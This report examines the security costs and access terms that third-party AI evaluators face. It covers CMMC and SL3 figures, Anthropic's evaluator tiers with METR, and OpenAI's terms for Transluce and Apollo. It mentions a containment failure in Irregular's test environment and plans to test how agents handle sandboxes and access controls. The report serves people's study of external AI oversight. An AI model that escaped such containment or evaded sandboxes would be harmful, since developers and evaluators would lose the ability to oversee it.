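Evaluators generally do not publish what they spend on security, so the best public figures come from defence contracting. In its 2024 CMMC rule, the US Defense Department estimated that a small company would pay about $105,000 for an outside Level 2 assessment and the yearly confirmations that follow. A self-assessment would cost about $37,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures themselves, because the department assumed contractors already had them.

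Level 3 is far more expensive. The department estimated a small company's engineering costs at about $2.7 million initially and $490,000 recurring. RAND's SL3 includes the Level 3 measures and also calls for a security team, whose salaries would probably cost more than the certificate.

These forecasts are for contractors, and a "small" company under US procurement rules may be much larger than an AI evaluator, but they still give an idea of scale. A nonprofit with 30 employees and steady grants could probably afford the Level 2 assessment. A university group that tests one model a year probably could not. Neither could afford Level 3 unless a developer or government paid for it.

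### Who gets shut out

Strict requirements therefore favour large evaluators, government institutes and consultancies that already hold certificates. They may also favour evaluators the developers like. Experts told Reuters that independence is already a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers. A developer's refusal on security grounds is particularly hard to challenge, because the developer can say that explaining the reason would reveal a weakness. A person Reuters interviewed said that what a company regards as vital intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

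A careless evaluator endangers developers' work as well as its own, because it may hold keys, transcripts and unpublished weaknesses from several developers at once, and one break-in can expose them all. The clearest example is Irregular's faulty test environment, which affected three developers, although that was a containment failure, not a theft.

Developers also have less reason to check an evaluator's security when they share that evaluator with others. If one developer pays for a thorough inspection of the platform, its rivals benefit without paying, and each may assume that another has already done one. A joint inspection with results shared among all clients would avoid this. The developers would have to agree on what to inspect, but they could do so without revealing anything about their models.

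The case for strict security is strong for an organisation that holds a copy of the weights or the secrets of several companies, but much weaker for a professor with one short-lived key that works only from a laptop supplied by the developer. Applying SL3 to both would exclude the professor without protecting much. A developer could instead set requirements for each type of asset and apply them equally to every applicant. A refused evaluator could then identify the requirement it had failed or show that a rival had received an exception.

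Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. These help protect independence and trade secrets, but they are harder on a small field where few people have the necessary skills.

### Working inside the developer

Evaluators can avoid the cost of certification by embedding with the developer. They work on its premises and equipment, so a small nonprofit does not need to build a secure cluster, but it depends on the developer for nearly everything. The developer supplies the computers, sets the permissions, and can normally record what happens on its machines, including the evaluators' notes. It also keeps most of the evidence when the work ends.

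Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and said it would pay for the work directly. The choice drew criticism because of the evaluator's business ties. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A large consultancy can afford strong security more easily than a nonprofit can, but it may also have more contracts to lose.

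The next dispute was over publication. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently moved on.

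Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access a week later. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may ask for redactions in a few narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

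METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. In the lowest tier, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve newer evaluators' reports while the two sides build a working relationship. Newer evaluators therefore need Anthropic's approval to publish criticism of it.

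OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI screens and approves the people Transluce sends, checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report.

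Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This protects unreleased models, but it also keeps the public from learning about what may be OpenAI's most capable systems. Transluce can still report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its limits. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

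If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had listed protecting against blind spots as one reason for outside assessment. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to others.

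Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public cannot tell who is right. A system that watches for insider threats may treat a file sent to an evaluator the same as one sent to a rival, so a developer needs to state in writing what staff may share and through which channel.

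The new arrangements also differ in whether anyone will examine the developer's own security. METR can report on Anthropic's safety practices and incidents, which could include how the company guards its models. OpenAI said in September that it wanted assessors to test how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's first four assessments focus on the models' behaviour and the safeguards around them. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.
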